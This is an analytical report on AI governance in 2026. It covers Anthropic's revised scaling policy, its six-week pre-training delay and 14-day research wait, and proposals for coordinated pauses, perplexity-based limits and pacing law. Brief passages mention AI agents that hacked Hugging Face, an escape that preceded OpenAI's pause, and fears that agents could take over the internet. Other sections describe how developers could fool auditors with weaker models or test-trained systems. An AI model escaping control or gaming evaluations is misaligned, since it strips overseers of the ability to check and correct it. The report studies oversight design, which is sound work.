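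Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and it refused to treat its rivals' conduct as an excuse. It wrote in a footnote on measuring risk that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose one. Anthropic could loosen the policy substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. An ordinary competitor with weak safeguards would hardly have qualified. In such an emergency, Anthropic would consult governments and argue its case in public as far as possible.

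In terms of Askell and colleagues' inequality, Anthropic had promised to pause whatever the value of *p*, the chance that the other side would pause too. But the promise was part of a policy that the board could amend after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to help choose its directors. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

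### What version 3 promises

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The demanding standards appear in the recommendations. For example, Anthropic thinks that once AI can greatly accelerate AI research, a developer should make a strong argument that neither its own staff nor even the most capable states could cause a catastrophe with stolen weights, and that the model has not picked up dangerous goals. Anthropic's plan for that point includes ambitious security research, logging of all critical development work, systematic alignment tests and public reports on risk. Anthropic could carry out this whole plan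 and still fall short of the standard it recommends.

An appendix sets out how Anthropic will respond to its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one | To delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
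| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good overall |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The first two promises cover cases in which a company loses fairly little by pausing, either because it is far enough ahead to stop alone without losing much (a high *b* in the inequality) or because its rivals are all careful and it would only be matching them. Anthropic does not promise to delay in a close race against even one careless developer, which is where it would have lost the most by keeping its 2023 promise.

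Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. OpenAI has the same difficulty with the clause that lets it weaken its safeguards if a rival is reckless. But OpenAI must keep its safeguards in place until it has confirmed the facts, whereas Anthropic does not have to stop unless it has evidence about its competitors.

The new policy does make it harder for Anthropic to quietly use rivals as an excuse. If it justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that other companies' models are already dangerous, it must publish that reasoning in a risk report, which both the board and the trust must approve. In April 2026 Anthropic also clarified that it can pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, even if the policy does not require it. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, keeps the sentence about not committing unilaterally, and Anthropic still listed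 that version as current on December 2.

### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. It argues that society's risk depends on what all developers do, so if one stopped while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It also argues that the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer, which called the pledge Anthropic's "defining safety promise".

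In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), RogerDearnaley illustrated this argument with numbers. If things have an 80% chance of going well when a careful company builds advanced AI quickly, but only 60% when a less careful one does, a careful company that drops out lowers the world's chances by 20 percentage points. The arithmetic is right, but each company makes its own estimates. If two rivals each believe they are the more careful one, both will keep going, though at least one of them is wrong.

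The argument is also stronger against abandoning frontier development than against pausing temporarily. A company that stops for six weeks does not leave frontier development to its competitors, as Anthropic showed in November. The company could have kept a promise of limited pauses and dropped the open-ended one. Still, a company that expects to break a promise does better to withdraw it openly than to leave it in place, and Anthropic published its reasons before the promise required it to stop.

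Anthropic's alternative to binding itself is a "Race to the Top" (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*), in which a company adopts a responsible practice and market forces push its rivals to copy it. In recruitment, for example, Amodei asks candidates who choose Anthropic because of some practice to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei says that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Amodei adds that the method works best for the leading company, although being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

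Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI closely, calls the recruiting effect "a cool dynamic" in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* but rejects the strategy. Mowshowitz argues that by racing towards superintelligence in order to lead on safety, Anthropic encourages its rivals to do both, and that its safety practices would remain "woefully inadequate" even if everyone copied them. Amodei concedes that a company can still lead by example from second place. If so, Anthropic has less to lose by slowing down than its February argument implies.

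Other critics care more about predictability. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) in early September that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". The 2023 policy had offered some predictability, because outsiders could read in advance what would make Anthropic stop.

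### The threshold that Anthropic crossed in November

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, sets two ways of reaching the company's threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is reached if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It is also reached if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Because progress compounds, doubling the rate squares the yearly gain. If a normal year brings a threefold gain in computing power and a threefold gain in algorithms, the overall gain is ninefold, and a year at double the rate brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

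On November 10, Anthropic stated in an amended share prospectus that it had met this threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), it based the decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen current models do. A safety document dated a day earlier had concluded that Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The nonprofit METR, which had examined Anthropic's private data, thought the company might have been late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

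The 2023 rules required a company to stop if it crossed a danger threshold without the matching safeguards. The current policy requires Anthropic to carry out the measures in its own plan, but not to pause. Anthropic's promise to delay when clearly ahead would be hard to invoke because, by Amodei's account, American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. So when Anthropic announced its delay 20 days later, it could have started the training run instead without breaking its published terms.

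### What Anthropic delayed

Amodei announced on November 30 that Anthropic would begin pre-training its next model in January 2027 instead of November 2026. The company had decided that the next generation required a higher standard of security and alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend) than it had reached. It wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights against theft and to improve the model's alignment. No incident or credible suspicion of one prompted the decision, and Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

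The risk of theft is a good reason to wait before pre-training rather than after it, because once training begins there are weights to steal, and a developer can't recall a stolen copy. Alignment is a weaker reason to wait before pre-training. Researchers can improve their methods on earlier models, but they can't observe the faults of a model that doesn't exist yet.

Anthropic has also slowed down at two stages after pre-training. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests, and it limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) treats the six weeks as a delay to a public release, but Amodei's figure applies to pre-training. The release pause is separate, and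 Amodei gave no length for it.

Anthropic was also moving technical staff from its core capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards. Dozens had already transferred and more than 100 others were following, including several of its most senior capability leads, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. The company also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number shows how much there was to repair, but it is weak evidence of how safe the weights are now, since one serious flaw can matter more than thousands of small ones.

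Anthropic's other research continued. Archimedes, a commenter under StanislavKrym's post, asked whether the company might have finished pre-training one set of models and planned to use the next weeks for later stages of training, which would make the "pause" part of its normal cycle. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that a fake pause would be so egregious that somebody inside would expose it. Neither could check whether the pause was real, and the doubt is reasonable. Anthropic has not published the original start date or said what its chips are doing in the meantime, and OpenAI's figures from August show how easily a developer can move chips to other work. The staff transfers are evidence against the suspicion, because a company that was only waiting for its normal cycle would have little reason to take senior people off capability work.

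### How much of a lead is six weeks?

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is about 1.4 months. If every day of delay costs a day of lead, it uses up these shares:

| Lead over the nearest rival | Share used up by six weeks |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 138% (the rival takes the lead) |
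| 2 months | 69% |
| 3 months | 46% |
| 6 months | 23% |
| 12 months | 12% |

By this calculation, Amodei is right about American competitors. A six-week delay would use up almost half of Anthropic's lead over a rival three months behind, and a rival one month behind would overtake it. Anthropic would lose a much smaller share of its lead over Chinese developers. Even if that lead were only six months, Anthropic would keep more than three quarters of it, so fear of Chinese competition is a poor argument against a single six-week delay. It is a better argument against repeated delays, because four of them would use up 92% of a six-month lead.

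The table assumes that rivals keep moving at full speed, but OpenAI had paused some of its training for 25 days since July. If each paused day delayed OpenAI as much as it delayed Anthropic, Anthropic's net loss to OpenAI would be 17 days, or 19% of a three-month lead. This is only a rough estimate because the two companies stopped different kinds of training.

Delaying one training run by six weeks probably delays the company's progress by much less than that. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, cites a model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario "AI 2027". In that model, the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff can spend the six weeks finding better training methods, and the run that starts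 in January can use them.

A loss of two or three days is about 2% to 3% of a three-month lead, compared with 46% in the table. Both figures can be right, because the table measures the delay in release and the smaller figure measures lost technical progress. Customers may get the next model six weeks later than planned, and Anthropic could lose sales and its place in the rankings as a result. But if the model is also better than the November version would have been, Anthropic's technical position has hardly changed. The delay is probably a substantial commercial sacrifice that slows AI development only slightly.

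### The 14-day wait

Anthropic also announced that for 14 days after it trains any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at improving future ones. Amodei calls this limit an experiment and may lengthen the period. It is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build even better ones.

The research time lost to a wait depends on how useful the new model is for research. If a new model would speed up Anthropic's research by 20%, staff using the old model for the 14 days would do work that would take 11.7 days with the new one, so they would lose 2.3 days. If the new model would double their speed, they would lose seven. The wait therefore delays research little when models improve gradually, and most when self-improvement is fast, which is also when a pause is most useful. Anthropic may be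 closer to the second case than the first. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that METR estimated in November that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that its researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI.

The losses recur with every new model. Lifland gives median estimates for waits that continue throughout the period of rapid progress:

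| Length of the wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are midpoints of wide ranges. Lifland generously assumes that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Anthropic's rule applies only to models that advance the frontier, and Anthropic decides which ones do. It could reduce the rule's effect by releasing improvements to its researchers in small steps, none of which counts as an advance.

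Lifland thinks a 14-day wait throughout the period would slow progress more than the six-week delay, which received most of the headlines. The wait slows research itself, whereas the delay happens once and lets research continue. In an outline for a law, Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, but he adopted only 14 days for Anthropic alone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and the race to keep up. The prisoner's dilemma would also predict this difference, since no company falls behind its competitors when all of them must wait.

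### Shareholders and the law

Anthropic slowed down at an awkward time. Its shares had begun trading on November 19 after the largest initial public offering on record, which raised $81 billion. They were priced at $83 in the offering and had dipped below that in the week before Amodei's essay.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement and closed at $106.45, 28% above the offering price. Karpf had pointed to the share sale as a reason to doubt that Anthropic would slow down, and a sharp fall would have supported that view. Investors showed no visible alarm at the pause, but a single day's rise is weak evidence that they welcome caution, because other news may have caused it and they may have judged that six weeks would hardly affect profits.

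The law gives Anthropic's board considerable discretion. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also names a public purpose. Delaware law, under which Anthropic is incorporated, requires directors of such companies to balance shareholders' financial interests against that purpose and the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects. Directors meet this duty if they are well informed, have no conflict of interest, and do not make a decision that no person of sound judgement would approve.

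Directors of ordinary companies can also pause a risky project, because courts rarely second-guess an informed decision made in good faith. But they have to justify the pause as serving shareholders' long-term interests, for example by preventing lawsuits. Anthropic's directors can openly accept a loss to shareholders to benefit the public. That would matter most in a long pause, when it becomes harder to argue that pausing also benefits shareholders.

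Shareholders can still sue if they think the directors got the balance wrong. In a listed company, those who sue must together hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the closing price of November 30, $2 million bought about 18,800 shares, a holding an investment fund could easily reach. Winning would be much harder because the law leaves so much to the directors' judgement.

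The same freedom protects a board that decides not to pause. Delaware lets only shareholders enforce the balancing duty, so a member of the public who thinks Anthropic is training a dangerous model cannot sue under it. Public benefit status removes a legal obstacle to stopping but does not create an obligation to stop. That obligation would have to come from a regulator or from the company's own policy, which no longer requires a pause in a close race. The commercial pressure also remains, since a company whose shares have fallen may find it harder to raise money for chips and to keep employees paid partly in stock.

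### Slowing down or stopping

Amodei writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and AI can be built safely. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if its leaders no longer believed AI could be built safely. Instead of a halt, Amodei prefers pacing development under rules that bind every developer.

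The AI Futures Project supports the waiting period and some of Amodei's other proposals but thinks they fall far short. Lifland argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and China's leaders seem determined to race, Lifland thinks the United States should resume development as slowly as it can without losing to China, while working to slow China down as well.

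Most of this disagreement stems from different estimates of how long it will take to learn to make superintelligent AI safe. In September, Amodei thought that another year or two of study could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland thinks it will take many years, even with AI speeding up the safety research. If Lifland is right, an American lead of 6 to 12 months is too short for a purely domestic slowdown to be enough, and a deal with China becomes essential. Even on Amodei's estimate, a full stop of one to two years would use up at least the whole lead, which helps explain why he prefers to study the models while continuing to build them, and to slow China by restricting its access to chips.

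Under Lifland's plan, the country that pauses first loses bargaining power as the other catches up. If China caught up as fast as the follower does in Gan's hypothetical scenario, negotiators would have 12 months before the American lead was gone, and China would have a reason to prolong the talks. Lifland's fallback is for the United States to resume development, which works only if American officials can tell early enough that the talks are failing. Amodei's course avoids that risk, but it depends on safety research keeping pace with models that Anthropic says are improving at twice the normal rate, or soon will be.

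## Proposals for a coordinated pause

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused on their own and decided for themselves when to resume. In a coordinated pause, several developers stop under shared conditions for starting, checking and ending the pause. The heads of the largest AI companies began asking for something like this three years after researchers had worked out how it could be done.

### The scheme of 2023

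The open letter called for a halt regardless of what the models could do. Six months later, in September 2023, *Coordinated pausing* by Alaga and Schuett of GovAI proposed that developers stop only when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and stop again each time another model fails one.

Every frontier model is first tested for dangerous abilities, such as finding security flaws, helping to develop biological weapons or manipulating people. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing and releasing similar models. The developer also restricts access to similar models that customers already use, and holds back research that would help others build one. Nobody can restrict access to a model once its weights are public, so participants would have to give up releasing frontier models openly.

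Next, the other developers learn of the failure and pause work on their own similar models, whereas under an ordinary safety framework a failure stops work at only one company. Alaga and Schuett reason that similar models are likely to develop similar abilities, so a rival that kept working might soon build a similarly dangerous model.

During the pause, the developer isolates the failed model, guards it against theft, studies why it failed, tries to make it safer and adds controls on its use. Work resumes when the model meets a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett suggest making this threshold stricter than the one that triggered the pause, with harder and more varied tests.

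They did not specify where either threshold should lie or how similar two models must be. They also knew of no existing tests of a model's ability to develop weapons or exploit software flaws. Developers have since created many of the missing tests, and OpenAI restricted Astra in August 2026 on the basis of one, but nothing obliged any rival with a comparable model to stop.

### Four ways to run it

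Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mainly in who holds the power at each step.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who tells the other developers | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Developers or outsiders | Anyone can read the published results | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer for itself |
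| Contract | An outside auditor | The developer whose model failed | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Law | An outside auditor | A regulator | The regulator, through investigations and fines | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

The voluntary version is the easiest to start, but Alaga and Schuett like it least because money or national interest can easily outweigh public pressure. They think a shared auditor comes closest to being both useful to society and acceptable to companies, though developers may hesitate to give one organisation the power to cost them billions of dollars. Legislation would take longer, and companies might lobby to weaken it. Alaga and Schuett still want it eventually, because it is the only version in which a body with democratic authority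 takes part in the decision.

A contract between rival developers to pause training might break antitrust law. To avoid this, each developer could sign a separate contract with a third party. For example, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, could make pausing a condition of membership.

### A failed test under the contract

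Suppose three developers, A, B and C, have signed such a contract, under which a model fails if it can break into more than 5 of 20 well-defended practice networks. The auditor finds that A's half-trained model can break into 8.

Developer A must now stop its training run and notify B and C. If it tells them only that a model failed the cybersecurity test, they can't work out which of their own models are similar and must also be stopped. Alaga and Schuett mention architecture, size, training data and computing power as possible measures of similarity, but these are among the details a developer least wants its rivals to know. If A reveals too much, B and C learn how to build the model that all three have agreed not to build.

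Developer A could have cheated before any of this by training its model to pass the tests or by giving the auditor a weaker version. Alaga and Schuett note that the version of GPT-4 that outsiders tested in 2023 was not the one OpenAI released. Keeping the test questions secret makes it harder to train a model to pass them. Comparing short digital fingerprints of the tested and released models' weights can show whether they are the same model. A could also delay notifying B and C, since the contract makes A responsible for telling them.

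B's best chance to cheat comes after the notice. If its model used as much computing power as A's but a different training method, B could decide that the two aren't similar, and it might be right. B could also stop its large run but keep improving its methods on small models, then apply what it learned when the pause ends, so that capabilities jump suddenly instead of rising gradually. Some of this work could pass as safety research, because techniques that make a model follow instructions better also make it more useful.

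A developer can also misuse the pause. A company in the lead might raise a false alarm to hold its rivals back. When the three developers vote on whether to resume, C may have lost nothing from the pause, because it had no similar model, and it would gain by keeping A idle for another month.

Finally, B can break the contract and pay the penalty, since courts often award damages instead of forcing a company to do what it promised. Suppose B has annual revenue of $40 billion, training through the pause would gain it $500 million, and the others have a 50% chance of proving a breach. A penalty of 1% of revenue then has an expected cost of $200 million, so B still profits by cheating. The penalty would have to reach 2.5% to cancel the gain. Alaga and Schuett recommend large penalties tied to revenue for this reason.

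A shared auditor would close several of these loopholes. It would send the notices itself, so Company A could not withhold a bad result, and it could compare the models without revealing Company A's training methods to Company B. It would also decide when work resumes, so companies with a stake in that decision would not vote on it. But it could not easily detect research on small models unless it had access to far more of each company than the models it tests.

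### Conditional offers, June to September 2026

By 2026 the companies had a new reason to want such an arrangement, because recursive self-improvement was no longer hypothetical. The Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published an essay on it in June. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Anthropic argued that the world lacked the tools to pace this process if it kept accelerating. Anthropic was making a case for building the tools, but this committed nobody to using them. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in the same month Amodei called for mandatory government testing for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks and for automated AI research.

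"Pacing the Frontier", the employees' statement of July 28, made the same point about missing tools. Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's, Shengjia Zhao. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many signatories "don't want a pause" but want the option of one, with a third party to support it. The condition was therefore that the tools must exist first, and a signature bound neither the signatory nor the employer. (Nolan counts more than 1,200 names; Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, gives 1,134.)

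Amodei went further on September 12 with a three-step plan. Amodei gave two reasons for the urgency: AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and a more capable version of the agents that hacked Hugging Face in July might, within 6 to 12 months, be able to take over the entire internet. Each step depends on a wider circle of participants:

- Each developer gives embedded evaluators lasting access close to an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for anyone, and asked governments to require it of the others.
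- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This requires the other companies to join and governments to clear the legal obstacles.
- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other complies.

Anthropic thus bound itself only to the first step, which lets outsiders check a slowdown but doesn't cause one.

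The replies came within nine hours. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now develops AI models and who had stayed out of earlier joint calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but "the details need working through". In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) sees the day as a possible turning point but doubts that the four executives mean the same thing by oversight or by "slow". None of the replies named a speed, a date or a condition for starting, so a company could endorse the plan and keep training at full speed without contradicting itself.

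OpenAI added its own conditions in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on September 21, which called for compatible national and international standards, common measurements and shared rules for reporting incidents. These would help companies compare their models, which any joint limit requires, but OpenAI did not commit to slowing down once they were in place.

### OpenAI's proposed limit

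On November 30, the day Anthropic announced its six-week delay, Anthropic and OpenAI both published proposals for limits on AI development. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want developers to agree on how far superintelligence (AI much more capable than people) may exceed human abilities. The limit could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. They still describe building smarter AI as imperative in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

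They propose to measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the *n* words that actually came next, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

If a model assigns four words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity.

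Perplexity suits a shared limit in some ways because it is a single number that developers can calculate throughout pre-training. But RL rewards a model for completing tasks rather than predicting text, so a long RL run could make a model much better at hacking while barely changing its perplexity. A limit based on perplexity alone would therefore miss some of the training that OpenAI paused in 2026. Scores also depend on the text used for the test, and a model that saw those passages in training will look better than it is.

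OpenAI's condition is that other developers reciprocate. Altman and Brockman write that every frontier laboratory should be willing to put human control before building superintelligence, and argue that without shared rules the cautious laboratories will fall behind. They suggest that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Their proposal doesn't bind any company, including OpenAI, and Constantin points out that they don't say where the threshold should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

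### Amodei's proposed law

Amodei asks Congress for legislation that would bind every company at or near the frontier. Each company would have to assess the risks whenever it began training a frontier model or using one internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, provided it followed a defined procedure.

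Two further rules would limit pace directly. The first is an industry-wide wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model can help improve future ones. An agency could lengthen this wait substantially. If a developer finished such a model on March 1, a 60-day wait would keep it out of research on its successors until April 30. The wait alone would not stop the company from selling the model in the meantime. In Anthropic's own 14-day version, staff can also use the new model for safety and security work immediately, according to *AI*, a newsletter post about the essay (Parekh, 2026).

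The other rule would bar companies from training or deploying models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security. This resembles Alaga and Schuett's legal version but would not need their step of notifying rivals. Each company would face the same thresholds, so a failure at one would not have to stop the others. The drawback is that a rival with a similar but untested model could carry on until its own test.

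The wait ends on a known date even if researchers have learned something alarming, whereas a threshold holds a model back until the evidence improves. Lifland supports the wait but would rather cap the computing power that companies devote to AI research than rely on thresholds. Disputes over whether a model is safe enough are unavoidable, Lifland thinks, while risk assessment is so immature. Lifland would still let the government block models, because Lifland thinks leaving the decision to companies would be worse.

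None of this is binding until Congress acts. Anthropic already follows parts of it, but Parekh notes that Amodei describes the company's steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

### The charge of regulatory capture

On the night of September 12, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape regulation to serve themselves, for instance by obtaining rules that they can afford to follow and newcomers can't.

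Anthropic has since met part of that challenge with its six-week delay and 14-day wait. OpenAI's September pause is weaker evidence because it followed an escape. Amodei's policy proposals are a better reply. A company seeking protection would want a weak federal law that overrode stricter state laws and shielded compliant companies from lawsuits. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei instead writes that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from liability for harm it carelessly causes.

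The details of these proposals could still allow regulatory capture. Amodei would apply the wait to models with "significantly greater capabilities", and its effect on competition depends on which model they are compared with. If it is the best model from any company, only the leader waits, and companies behind it can catch up. If it is the company's own previous model, a newcomer would have to wait after every large step towards the frontier, which would protect the companies already there. The choice of metric could also favour some companies. OpenAI had published its own perplexity scores a week before Altman and Brockman proposed perplexity as the common measure.

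### China and the length of the wait

Berkowitz observed in September that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart. Amodei accepts much of this objection, writing in his September essay that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead and create "significant national security risk".

In 2023 Alaga and Schuett argued that fears of China catching up during a pause were overblown. They expected American pauses to be too short for China to gain much ground, and American export controls to keep the best chips out of Chinese hands. They also thought Chinese companies had little incentive to build frontier language models, because they feared the Communist Party's reaction. That last argument is less convincing now, given how small Amodei thinks the American lead is. He still makes the other two, arguing that the lead is large enough to allow reasonable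 precautions and that the United States can protect it by tightening chip controls. The American and Chinese governments also plan to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is a small step towards cooperation.

Other critics think the proposals would barely slow AI development. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposed wait using the AI Futures Project's model of how AI progress might accelerate. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is modest because researchers keep using the previous AI system, which is only slightly worse. These results fit Lifland's estimates, but both come from the same group's modelling, so they do not confirm each other. Amodei had hoped to gain an extra year or two, about three to six times the 126-day delay.

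The agency could lengthen the wait, which is the best answer to these critics. In Gould and Bostock's results, increasing the wait by 46 days, from 14 to 60, delays superintelligence by another 89 days. If that ratio held for longer waits, a wait of about six months would delay superintelligence by a year. An agency could make that change much faster than Congress could pass a new law, provided the system for enforcing the shorter wait already existed. Lifland, who wants far more than Amodei does, also sees value in practising the technique now.

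Competition with China limits how long a delay an agency could impose. A 126-day delay would use up about 70% of a six-month lead, or 35% of a 12-month one, and a one-year delay would use up either lead entirely. These figures probably overstate the loss, because followers that copy the leader, as in Gan's scenario, would slow down too. Still, any wait long enough to satisfy critics who think 60 days is too weak is likely to be too long for those who worry about China, unless export controls widen the lead or China accepts a similar rule. Amodei relies mainly on export controls, and Lifland on negotiation.

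### What a working scheme must still define

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, argues that nobody yet knows what pacing means in practice, and that policymakers will turn to a flawed version unless someone develops a better one first. The proposals so far share the same few gaps.

The first is the trigger for a pause. Alaga and Schuett set no threshold, OpenAI has named a measure but no number, and the phrase "significantly greater capabilities" is very vague. Someone would have to measure each model against a fixed starting point to catch a developer that advances in small steps, as Anthropic could under its 14-day rule. Even a detailed definition can leave room for doubt, as Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research did in November.

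The condition for ending a pause also needs care. A fixed date is easy to enforce and companies can plan around it, but the danger may outlast it. A safety test avoids that problem, but if the test isn't achievable, the pause could become an unintended ban. Alaga and Schuett suggest a stricter threshold for resuming. If a model fails the test with 6 networks out of 20 and training can resume at 5, chance alone could restart training and stop it again a week later. Requiring 2 or fewer would make that much less likely.

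The evidence an inspector needs depends on the rule. Records of chip use can confirm a halt in training. For a waiting period, the inspector needs records of what researchers used the new model for, and a company could disguise prohibited use by labelling it safety work. For a capability threshold, the inspector must confirm that the company continued training the same model that was tested. Embedded evaluators could in principle check all of these, which is why Amodei put them first.

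Someone must also decide when a model has failed and when work can resume. Amodei would give that job to a government agency. OpenAI has so far said only that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. If companies want to start before any law exists, they can hire a common auditor or decide among themselves. Alaga and Schuett warn that rivals could raise antitrust concerns by deciding together when each may resume.

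## The antitrust suit over a joint slowdown

On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow improvement of their competing models. Six days earlier, Amodei had published his plan for pacing AI development, and leaders of the other three companies had endorsed it. The plaintiffs are in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They want to represent everyone in the country who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini.

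The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, is in the federal court for the Northern District of California. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that, as of October 3, the plaintiffs had served all four companies, but none had responded and no judge had certified a class. The companies' responses were due on October 14 and 15, and the court scheduled the first case conference for December 23.

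### An alleged agreement in public

The plaintiffs allege that the AI companies' deal was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the replies of Musk, Altman and Hassabis as the acceptance. As confirmation, they cite a September 15 statement by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. They also allege that company representatives have met regularly in a working group since July. The plaintiffs cite no internal documents or confidential witnesses in the complaint, and they don't accuse the companies of inventing their safety concerns.

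Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. The plaintiffs use both remarks as evidence that the companies knew about the legal risk and went ahead anyway. If a court accepts this reasoning, a company that publicly asks for permission to cooperate will create evidence for anyone who later sues it.

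The public statements may still be too vague to prove an agreement, since the executives endorsed pacing without committing to any terms. Companies can also legally lobby the government together, and much of the essay was a request for government action. The working group could be more damaging, because rivals can make commitments in private meetings, but its members may have discussed only how to test models. Lehane's remark did not mention SpaceXAI, so the case against that company depends largely on Musk's post.

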